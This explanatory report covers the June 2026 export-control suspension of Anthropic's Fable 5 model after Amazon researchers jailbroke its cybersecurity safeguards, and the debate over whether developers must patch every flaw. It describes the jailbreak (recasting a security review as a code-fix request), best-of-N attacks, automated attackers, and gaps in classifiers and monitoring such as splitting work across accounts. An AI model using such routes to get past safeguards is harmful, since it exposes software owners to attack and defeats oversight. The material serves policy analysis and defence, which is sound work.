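# Should Frontier AI Developers Have to Patch Every Vulnerability in a Released Model?

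## The Fable 5 suspension and the demand to patch every flaw

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model, a system that writes text and computer code. Its developer, the US company Anthropic, released it to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department placed the model under export controls, and Anthropic switched it off for all customers worldwide. The government acted after hearing from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 after adding another safeguard against the technique Amazon had reported.

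The suspension drew public attention to a question that had mostly concerned specialists, which is whether developers must fix every way around a released model's protections, however minor. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's "AI czar", said that Anthropic must. Anthropic replied that no developer can promise perfect protection and that this flaw had let nothing dangerous through.

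Nearly everyone who has described the flaw has a stake in how it is judged. Anthropic sells the model. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing, and sells access to Fable 5, as its cloud division AWS (2026) announced on the day of the release. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors, after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, notes that Anthropic is contesting the label in court. It therefore matters who made each claim about the flaw and whether anyone without a stake has checked it.

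### Safeguards, jailbreaks and patches

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers restrict who may use their models, monitor use for signs of abuse, and train the models to refuse certain requests. Many also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. When a classifier on Fable 5 flags a cybersecurity request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified.

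Anthropic released the same underlying model on the same day under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. At first, only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic started that program in April to give cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software access to its strongest models. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 has stronger cybersecurity capabilities than any other model in the world, and anyone who could remove all the safeguards on Fable 5 would in effect have Mythos 5.

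A jailbreak, which some sources call a "bypass", is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior. For example, it might get a model to point out errors in a certain kind of program while the model still refuses to write malicious software. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors, so an attacker could use the same trick to get help with finding a way into a network, writing the code to get in, and moving around once inside. Testers each set their own threshold between the two.

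A software vulnerability is a flaw in an ordinary program that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing check that lets a stranger read another customer's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change that fixes it. A programmer can often remove the flaw completely by rewriting the faulty lines. A model has no such lines, so to patch a jailbreak, a developer usually retrains a classifier or trains the model further, which makes the jailbreak work less often.

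The two kinds of flaw are easy to confuse in the Fable 5 affair because the jailbreak got the model to find software vulnerabilities. Sacks added to the confusion by calling the jailbreak itself a "vulnerability".

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the company worked with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object.

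On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' findings. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). At least five other companies, also unnamed, called senior officials that evening and the next morning. It is unclear why Amazon was testing the safeguards. Nolan cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

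Accounts of the next day differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and turned to export controls as a last resort. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the effort at nearly 24 hours, which would mean it began almost as soon as Amazon called. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Both could be true, since officials may have spent the morning pressing Anthropic about a jailbreak and mentioned a national security threat only at 1 p.m.

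Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He told Amodei that the issue needed to be resolved quickly and that a letter was on its way. Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specifics of the security concern. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a single unnamed US official cited by Axios, Amodei realized that this meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick back that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

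The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too because of how export controls work. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that US law counts giving a controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export, even when that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered a programmer in Berlin, a foreign student in Boston and Anthropic's own noncitizen engineers. To keep serving only US citizens, Anthropic would have had to establish each user's nationality at the moment of use. It had no reliable way to do this, and the order took effect immediately, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

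### Sacks's post, the open letter and the talks

Sacks set out the administration's side on X on Saturday, June 13. He presented his points as what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account of the calls between officials and Amodei is second-hand. He wrote that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, and that if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's cyber capabilities get them. He added that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon in need of regulation, and had championed the guardrails on Fable. He stated the demand most broadly when he wrote, "If there is a vulnerability — big or small — it is Anthropic’s responsibility to patch."

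According to the rest of the post, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak, the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that the administration had acted "reluctantly", that it wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that anyone who tied the order to the Pentagon dispute was wrong. A senior official was harsher the next day, blaming the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities for damaging the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

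Anthropic has not said publicly whether Amodei refused a request to repair the flaw, but it did object to withdrawing the model. On June 12 it wrote that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. On Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had over 40 signatories by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and about 100 by the following afternoon, including people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos. The signatories conceded that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and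 turning them into working attacks, but denied that they are "uniquely good" at it. According to SC Media, they said the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that several other models could do the same work, including Kimi, an open-source Chinese model that the US could not recall. They warned that the order took the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

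The letter deserves some weight because its signers use such models in their daily work, but most of them had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence of what practitioners think AI models in general can already do, but much weaker evidence about the jailbreak that led to the order.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that same weekend. The unnamed US official who described the talks to Axios said the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects government systems, both judged the changes not good enough, the official said, and Anthropic made more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went line by line with government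 specialists through how the models behave under stress. The White House science office, the Treasury and Cairncross also took part, and the agency heads gave their approval one after another.

On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organizations. Limiting access to a short list of approved users is itself a safeguard. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

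### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's report is not public, according to *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and co-authored the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it.

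By her account, the researchers assembled open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied with a request to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to produce scripts that test whether the fixes work.

Anthropic's description changed. Its June 12 statement referred to "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, said that the model had identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, had produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Neither the earlier statement nor Moussouris's post mentions that demonstration. She may be describing the same output under another name, since a script that tests a repair often has to attempt what the repair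 should prevent, and so can look much like an exploit. Neither she nor Anthropic confirms that the two are the same.

The dispute stems from the overlap between testing and attacking. A model must find a flaw before it can fix it, and, as Kahn points out, an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in someone else's code. Security professionals call such skills dual use. The report can therefore be read as a record of routine maintenance or of a model doing what its safeguards should have stopped, and the facts as both sides give them fit either reading.

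Sacks and the officials took the second view. Sacks found it hard to see how a jailbreak that let someone operate a cyberweapon could not be serious. The sources who told Axios about Amazon's call said that the researchers had reached portions of Mythos that pose a national security threat. A US official later said that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. None of these claims came with results that outsiders could examine. The most specific claim on the government's side is the conclusion reportedly reached by the NSA and CAISI, but it concerns the quality of Anthropic's first repairs. Neither agency's reasoning about how dangerous the original jailbreak was is public.

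A more serious allegation has even less evidence behind it. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a China-linked group. In Nolan's summary, the group used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered, while in the Tom's Hardware summary it gained access to Mythos, which may not be the same event. Semafor said it was unclear how the government had arrived at the suspicion or what evidence it had. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

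Anthropic's main evidence comes from giving other models the same tasks. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, all of which it describes as less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. If that is right, an attacker using this jailbreak could do nothing that other available models didn't already allow. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos and gave access only to routine defensive work of a kind that Fable 5 blocks out of caution.

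The claim is first-hand and precise enough for others to test. But it comes from Anthropic, whose product was off the market, and the company cites no independent repetition of its tests. Amazon's researchers may have something close to one, since Moussouris says they put their requests to Mythos and an Opus model as well as Fable 5. She does not say how the answers compared, and a published comparison would do much to settle the point.

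Even if confirmed, the result would show only that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's sample. It would leave open what Fable 5 might have found, after the same request, in code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can detect. Anthropic says its classifiers guard the dangerous tasks separately, so a user who gets past the outermost safeguards still faces most of the protection. Nothing in the published accounts contradicts this. Kahn also writes that the jailbreak, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which is to find several vulnerabilities and chain them into a whole attack without human help. Sacks, however, treated the guardrails as the only thing between the public and a cyberweapon, and on that view any way around them is alarming, regardless of what users have obtained through it so far.

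Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail, arguing that defenders must be able to ask a model to repair a file, explain the repair and write tests for it. In her view the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and trying to fix it would only make the model worse at defense.

She is the closest thing to an outside check on the report, but an imperfect one, because Anthropic chose her and she signed the open letter. However, she also serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". That may help explain why her opinion did not calm the dispute, but it doesn't affect whether she described the experiment correctly.

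Her prediction about a fix was half right. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", which is Anthropic's wording. This seems to conflict with the US official's account that CAISI sent the first repairs back, although an evaluator can think well of the safeguards overall and still want one flaw fixed.

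### What officials asked Anthropic to fix

Officials' known requests were narrower than Sacks's sentence. According to the US official, Lutnick told Amodei that "the issue" needed resolving. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it hoped to see Fable 5 back in general release once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". The NSA and CAISI reportedly wanted a better fix than the first one. These statements all concern the jailbreak in Amazon's report, and none includes the much larger demand that all jailbreaks be blocked before the model could return.

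Sacks's sentence does go further because it covers any flaw, "big or small". It assigns responsibility without specifying how soon a patch must come, how well it must work, or whether the model has to stay offline in the meantime. He addressed it to Anthropic alone and based it on Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. An administration official gave Axios a related reason for singling out the company, saying that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The open letter disputes that claim. How Fable 5's safeguards compare with those on GPT-5.5 is a separate question.

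At the end of June, the government accepted more modest terms. On the day the controls were lifted, Anthropic said publicly that it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof, and that it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks in Fable 5 and some harmful ones. In its published commitments to the government, Anthropic promised to investigate and report "significant" jailbreaks quickly, but did not promise to fix every minor one. Fable 5 went back on sale the morning after the controls were lifted.

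## The case for making developers fix every flaw, and the case against

Sacks's sentence could impose any of four duties on a developer:

- to find and fix every flaw before release
- to fix every flaw that someone reports after release
- to keep the model off the market until it has fixed a reported flaw
- to pay for the harm that a flaw causes

Sacks's words most directly support a duty to repair reported flaws, since a developer can only patch a flaw it knows about, and "big or small" includes minor ones. Elsewhere in his post, he wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take Fable 5 down, which supports a duty to withdraw the model. But he thought that jailbreak was serious, so the passage doesn't show that he would withdraw a model over a trivial one. He said nothing about compensation.

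He also didn't ask for a flawless model at release, although other officials may have. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but it doesn't identify the officials.

The usual objection, that nobody can build a perfectly secure model, applies mainly to the demand for a flawless release. Repairing known flaws is more realistic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Any developer can switch off a model that it hosts, and most could pay for at least some of the harm. Whether developers should have to do these things depends on the argument for requiring them.

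### The argument in steps

Sacks never set out a formal argument, but his post and the officials' remarks supply most of one:

1. The model underneath Fable 5 is dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Only the safeguards separate that model from the public.
3. When a safeguard fails, the public gets the dangerous model.
4. Anthropic built the model, profits from it and understands it best.
5. Therefore, Anthropic must close every failure in the safeguards.

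Supporters can add that small flaws may combine into a large one, that government agencies lack the staff to track down jailbreaks themselves, and that Anthropic had spent months publicly warning how dangerous Mythos was.

Even if all four premises are true, Anthropic's special position doesn't settle how much it must do. It is a reason to give the job to Anthropic rather than to Amazon, the Commerce Department or the users. A building's owner is the right person to maintain its fire doors, but that doesn't mean the building must close whenever a door has a minor fault. The conclusion that Anthropic must fix every flaw has to rest on the third premise, because if any failure gives access to the whole dangerous model, then every failure is worth fixing.

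### How dangerous the underlying model is

Anthropic can hardly dispute the first premise, given its claims about Mythos 5. The premise also has some outside support. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated environments that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

A more dramatic claim surfaced on June 11, the day Amazon called the administration. According to a post quoted in *The Once and Future Fable 4*, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that in a test, Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The article accepts that the result was a big deal, but it attributes the wording to a series of misunderstandings and says some people in government got carried away. CyberScoop reported that Warner himself questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order.

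Other experts doubt that Mythos is unique. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) writes that a Prague company reproduced the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller model and a better "harness", the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools and user. He thinks Fable 5 stood out because it needed far less expertise from its user. That still supports the premise, because a tool that lets beginners do what only experts could do before adds to the danger, even if experts gain little.

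Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency for warning about Mythos and then playing down a jailbreak. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* notes that Amodei said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death". Anthropic told the government that this particular jailbreak had not reached the dangerous capabilities, which is consistent with believing that some jailbreaks would be catastrophic. The charge would be fair if Anthropic had instead called Mythos harmless.

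### What a failed safeguard exposes

The second premise is roughly true, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. But the several safeguards don't all fail together. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it monitors use to shut down attacks that get past the classifiers. An attacker also needs a weak target. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the government should focus on hardening computer systems rather than policing models. That is sensible advice, but it does little to protect organizations that haven't yet hardened their systems.

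The third premise is not true in general, because only a universal jailbreak comes close to giving an attacker full use of the dangerous model. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also separates universal jailbreaks from the rest in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

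A better version of the premise is that officials have reason to treat a new jailbreak as serious until someone has tested it. When a report first arrives, nobody knows how widely the jailbreak applies, and a technique that looks narrow may work on many other tasks. This uncertainty justifies urgent investigation and perhaps a brief pause, but not the same response after testing has shown the flaw to be minor.

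In ordinary software, several minor flaws can add up to a major one, as Mythos's chained attacks show. Jailbreaks might combine in a similar way if one trick got the model to find a weakness and another got it to write the exploit. But Sacks gave no example of this, and an attacker who needed several tricks would have to get each of them past the monitoring.

Attackers can also learn from partial success. CNAS describes a method that the UK institute developed in February 2026, in which the attacker distorts harmful prompts until some get through, then uses the success rate as a score to improve the attack. Small failures therefore matter, but patching each reported jailbreak would not necessarily remove that signal, which comes from the model's responses to a large batch of prompts.

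### Help that attackers can already get

A jailbreak that exposes something harmful may not make the world more dangerous if attackers can get the same help from another model without a jailbreak. Patching Fable 5 would then merely send them elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument when it reported that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026), he said that if the jailbreak were a real problem, its critics could easily prove it by pointing the model at a real codebase, which would be a much better test than code with planted flaws.

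Jenkins gave a cruder demonstration in the week after the order. He said he had used a Claude model weaker than Fable 5 to take over a machine with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If so, a model the order did not cover could provide some of the help that worries officials.

But the argument is weaker when every developer uses it. Anthropic can point to GPT-5.5 and OpenAI can point to Claude Opus 4.8, so neither has a reason to fix anything and the help stays available everywhere. Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, seems to have had this wider problem in mind. Two sources told Herrera and Nolan that he stressed to officials his concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. On that view, rivals offering the same help is a reason to ask more of them, but still a poor reason to withdraw only Fable 5.

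Two models that give "the same help" may also take different amounts of effort to use. If Schneier is right that Fable 5 takes less skill to prompt, a beginner might get from it what only an expert could get from an older model. Comparing only the final outputs would miss this, so a fair comparison would also include how much skill and how many attempts each model required.

### Who should do the work

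The fourth premise is the easiest to accept. Only Anthropic can retrain Fable 5's classifiers, and it holds the records of how people use the model. It recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so it can also afford the work.

The claim that agencies lack the staff for this is plausible, but the closest evidence describes an agency restricted by orders, which more staff alone wouldn't change. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the policy group Foundation for American Innovation, said in June that CAISI was on "lockdown", according to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of his remarks. He said it could not attend meetings or publish research, while offices without technical expertise made the decisions.

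Even if Anthropic makes the repairs, the government still has work to do. Someone other than the developer has to decide whether a patch is good enough, as CAISI and the NSA reportedly did in June. A duty to fix every flaw would require many more such decisions. Sacks does not seem to want a permanent licensing office to make them. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he accused Amodei in August of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers.

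### How a zero-flaw rule affects disclosure

A rule that penalizes developers for every known flaw probably makes them look harder for flaws before release, because a flaw found in testing delays the release, while one that a customer finds later could force the developer to withdraw the product. After release, the incentive can reverse. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak in its own model must choose between reporting it, which may get the model suspended, and keeping quiet in the hope that nobody else notices.

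When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it announced a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks. If any submission could take the model off the market, a company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to close the program or to define "jailbreak" so narrowly that few submissions counted.

Outside testers would feel the pressure too. After Amazon's report led to the suspension, an Amazon engineer said employees were joking that the company had "snitched". The next partner to find a minor flaw may hesitate to report it to an official.

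Mowshowitz's account of the affair, if true, would make the problem worse. In his version, an engineer truthfully answered "yes" to a mandatory question about jailbreaks, a reviewer without technical knowledge was frightened by the answer, and the alarm spread up to the White House. The show notes summarizing his account give no source for it, and it differs from Herrera and Nolan, where Jassy raised the flaw on a call that officials had scheduled about something else. But if his version is even partly right, engineers learned from the affair to be less frank on forms.

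Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers already lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. If companies can usually fix the flaws they hear about, then each time a rule discourages a report, a fixable flaw will probably stay open.

This argument is strong against automatic withdrawal but much weaker against a duty to repair. A researcher who knows that the developer must act on a report has more reason to send one. Lawmakers could also penalize developers that conceal flaws, but the penalty would deter them only if someone was likely to find out.

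### The option of not releasing the model

Anthropic's broadest defense is that no developer can promise perfect protection. The best reply is that a company has to secure a dangerous model only if it offers that model to the public. This doesn't demand the impossible, because a company that can't secure a model can comply by not releasing it, just as an engineer who can't make a bridge safe has to keep it closed.

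Anthropic had already shown that a developer could withhold a model from general release. In April it offered Claude Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at attacking software to release more widely. The project had 12 launch partners, and about 40 more US software companies joined later. The restriction doesn't appear to have deterred investors. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages for fear of misinformation. According to Techzine, Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the announcement. Techzine also notes that GPT-2 now looks like a toy, so the example shows that developers can delay a release, but also that their fears can soon seem outdated.

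An administration official objected that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur. The Decoder answered that anyone who works closely with these models knows that. The objection still has force under the withholding argument, because if Anthropic expected some people to jailbreak the model and released it anyway, it accepted a risk on behalf of everyone whose software those people might attack. Anthropic was honest to admit the risk in advance, but that doesn't show the risk was acceptable.

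Anthropic agrees with part of this. In its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It objected that this order had not gone through such a process.

Some people outside the administration supported the government's intervention. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, welcomed the order as proof that the government can stop an AI company, despite what he saw as bad motives and poor execution. He wants to freeze the capability of the most advanced models at its current level. Judd Rosenblatt, head of the AI company AE Studio, urged safety researchers to be glad that the government was taking the subject seriously. Both men support the government's power to stop a release, but in The Cognitive Revolution's summary, neither rests his case on the Amazon jailbreak or says that developers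 must patch every small flaw.

### What withholding would cost

Security professionals answer that withholding a model harms the people it is meant to protect. Moussouris argues that a model's guardrails can make software bugs harder to find but don't remove them. If defenders can't use the best models, the bugs stay until an attacker finds them. Moussouris compares strict guardrails to giving China extra penalty shots while tying the hands of America's goalkeeper. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy restricts defenders but not attackers, and that adversaries probably already have models almost as powerful.

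These are good objections to the June order, which took Mythos 5 away from approved defenders as well as Fable 5 from the public. They are weaker against a restricted release like the one in April, which was designed to give defenders a head start. A restricted release still denies the model to defenders who aren't on the list, such as a small software company or a hospital abroad, and to everyone who wants it for something unrelated to security. Anthropic says it accepted more false positives in Fable 5 so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

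Restricted access can fail as well. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organizations that would get Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any basis for linking it to China. Whether or not the suspicion was correct, a list of trusted users is an imperfect safeguard, so a rule that allowed no flaws would forbid the April release too.

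Opponents of withholding also argue that rivals are close behind. Schneier assumes that other leading developers are at most a few months behind and that open-source models are less than a year behind, so a ban can only delay the problem. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* describes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as having no guardrails and matching Mythos on benchmarks. If it also matches Mythos in practice, withholding Fable 5 keeps very little from a capable attacker. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, expects only responsible developers to add guardrails, but he still thinks the effort is worthwhile.

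On its own, the argument from rivals is too broad, because it would also justify releasing Fable 5 with no safeguards, which Anthropic doesn't propose. A delay can also be valuable. Schneier doubts that governments would use the time well, but he also reports that the organizations with early access to Mythos used it to find and patch many vulnerabilities in their own software. Later models can't help anyone exploit those patched vulnerabilities, even if the models have no safeguards.

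The case for withholding a model, or withdrawing it after release, therefore depends on how much harm the release would add and what defenders could do with the extra time, and both vary from one model to another. Ben Hayum, who wrote the CNAS analysis, recommends that the government first reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge how dangerous it is. Officials could then choose a response, from a simple patch to identity checks or an end to public access. Under that procedure, the government itself would have made the comparison with other models that Anthropic published on June 30, and would have done so before any decision to take Fable 5 offline.

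## How safeguards on a released model block misuse

Anthropic layers several safeguards on Fable 5 because it doesn't expect any one of them to stop all misuse. With this approach, called defense in depth, an attacker has to get past every layer. If one layer misses 3 harmful requests in 100 and another misses 1 in 100, the two together miss 3 in 10,000, as long as their failures are unrelated. Attackers try to make the layers fail together by writing prompts that get past several at once.

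### One request through the layers

Suppose a user pastes in the code of a company's file server and asks Fable 5 to find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it.

A user first needs an account. Account rules keep the public from using Mythos 5, but Fable 5 is open to the public, so its rules mostly work after the fact, when the developer bans someone it has caught. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI similarly says that it can revoke access, and it lists weapons development, destruction of systems and attempts to get around its safeguards among the uses it may prohibit. But a ban does little against an attacker who uses someone else's account. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

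According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic trained the system on harmful cybersecurity exchanges, on imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and on attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools on its own, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

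The classifiers are best at catching requests that state their purpose openly, as the file-server request does. In one test, the model made 410 attempts to build exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them. However, they took 27 turns on average to do so, and the model may already have done some useful work by then. The task was also undisguised, and a request that resembles ordinary maintenance, like the one Amazon's researchers used, is harder to catch.

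If a request gets past the classifiers, the model may still refuse it because of its training. Anthropic tested this on Mythos 5 without the added safeguards, using single harmful prompts in seven languages. The model avoided helping with the harm about 97% of the time. The prompts covered 16 policy areas, so the result is weak evidence about cybersecurity in particular.

The model can also take earlier parts of a conversation into account. In another test, a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one by one, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what it had produced in response to the earlier ones. It doesn't have that context when a user spreads the requests over several conversations.

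The classifiers check the model's output as well as the request, so they can catch the model writing a working exploit even when the user asked only for a "test" of the file server. 10a Labs, an outside tester, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past safeguards like Fable 5's and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared, not just to risky keywords. An attacker can still get harmless-looking pieces through one at a time and assemble them elsewhere.

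In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 automatically. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a refusal and a reason for it, unless they have set up a fallback. Either way, the user learns that the classifiers blocked the request. This is fair to honest users, but it also helps someone testing variations of a jailbreak.

The handover to Opus 4.8 reduces the help an attacker gets but doesn't eliminate it. When Anthropic tested the models on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a complete working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Opus 4.8's safeguards are also weaker than Fable 5's. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could work for up to 400 turns and go back whenever it was blocked. It completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.8, compared with 5% on Fable 5. The handover therefore makes sense only if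 Opus 4.8 adds little to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

OpenAI also uses several layers of safeguards. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* groups them by stage, from model design through further training and testing to monitoring after release. Its automated detection combines classifiers and reasoning models with blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Hash-matching can catch a copy of a known illegal image, but it is little use against newly written malware, so OpenAI has to rely mostly on classifiers and reasoning models to detect that. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the state of such measures "nascent" in a report on its members' safeguards.

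### Monitoring and the 30-day rule

Some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If a classifier caught 99% of them and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 100 variations would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Variations on one prompt probably tend to fail together, so the true chance is likely lower. But a hundred near-identical prompts are easy to notice if someone keeps a record.

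This was Anthropic's reason for keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days. The rule took effect on the day of the release and covered all prompts to and outputs from Mythos-class models, on every platform that offered them. It affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider discards prompts and outputs after processing them. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

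Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and doing so leaves an entry in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

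Monitoring can catch espionage campaigns, data extortion and new jailbreaks that the classifiers missed. Because it works on stored conversations, it may come too late to prevent the first attack. It can also miss an attacker who splits the work among many accounts, or spreads it over so long a period that the early requests are deleted before the later ones arrive.

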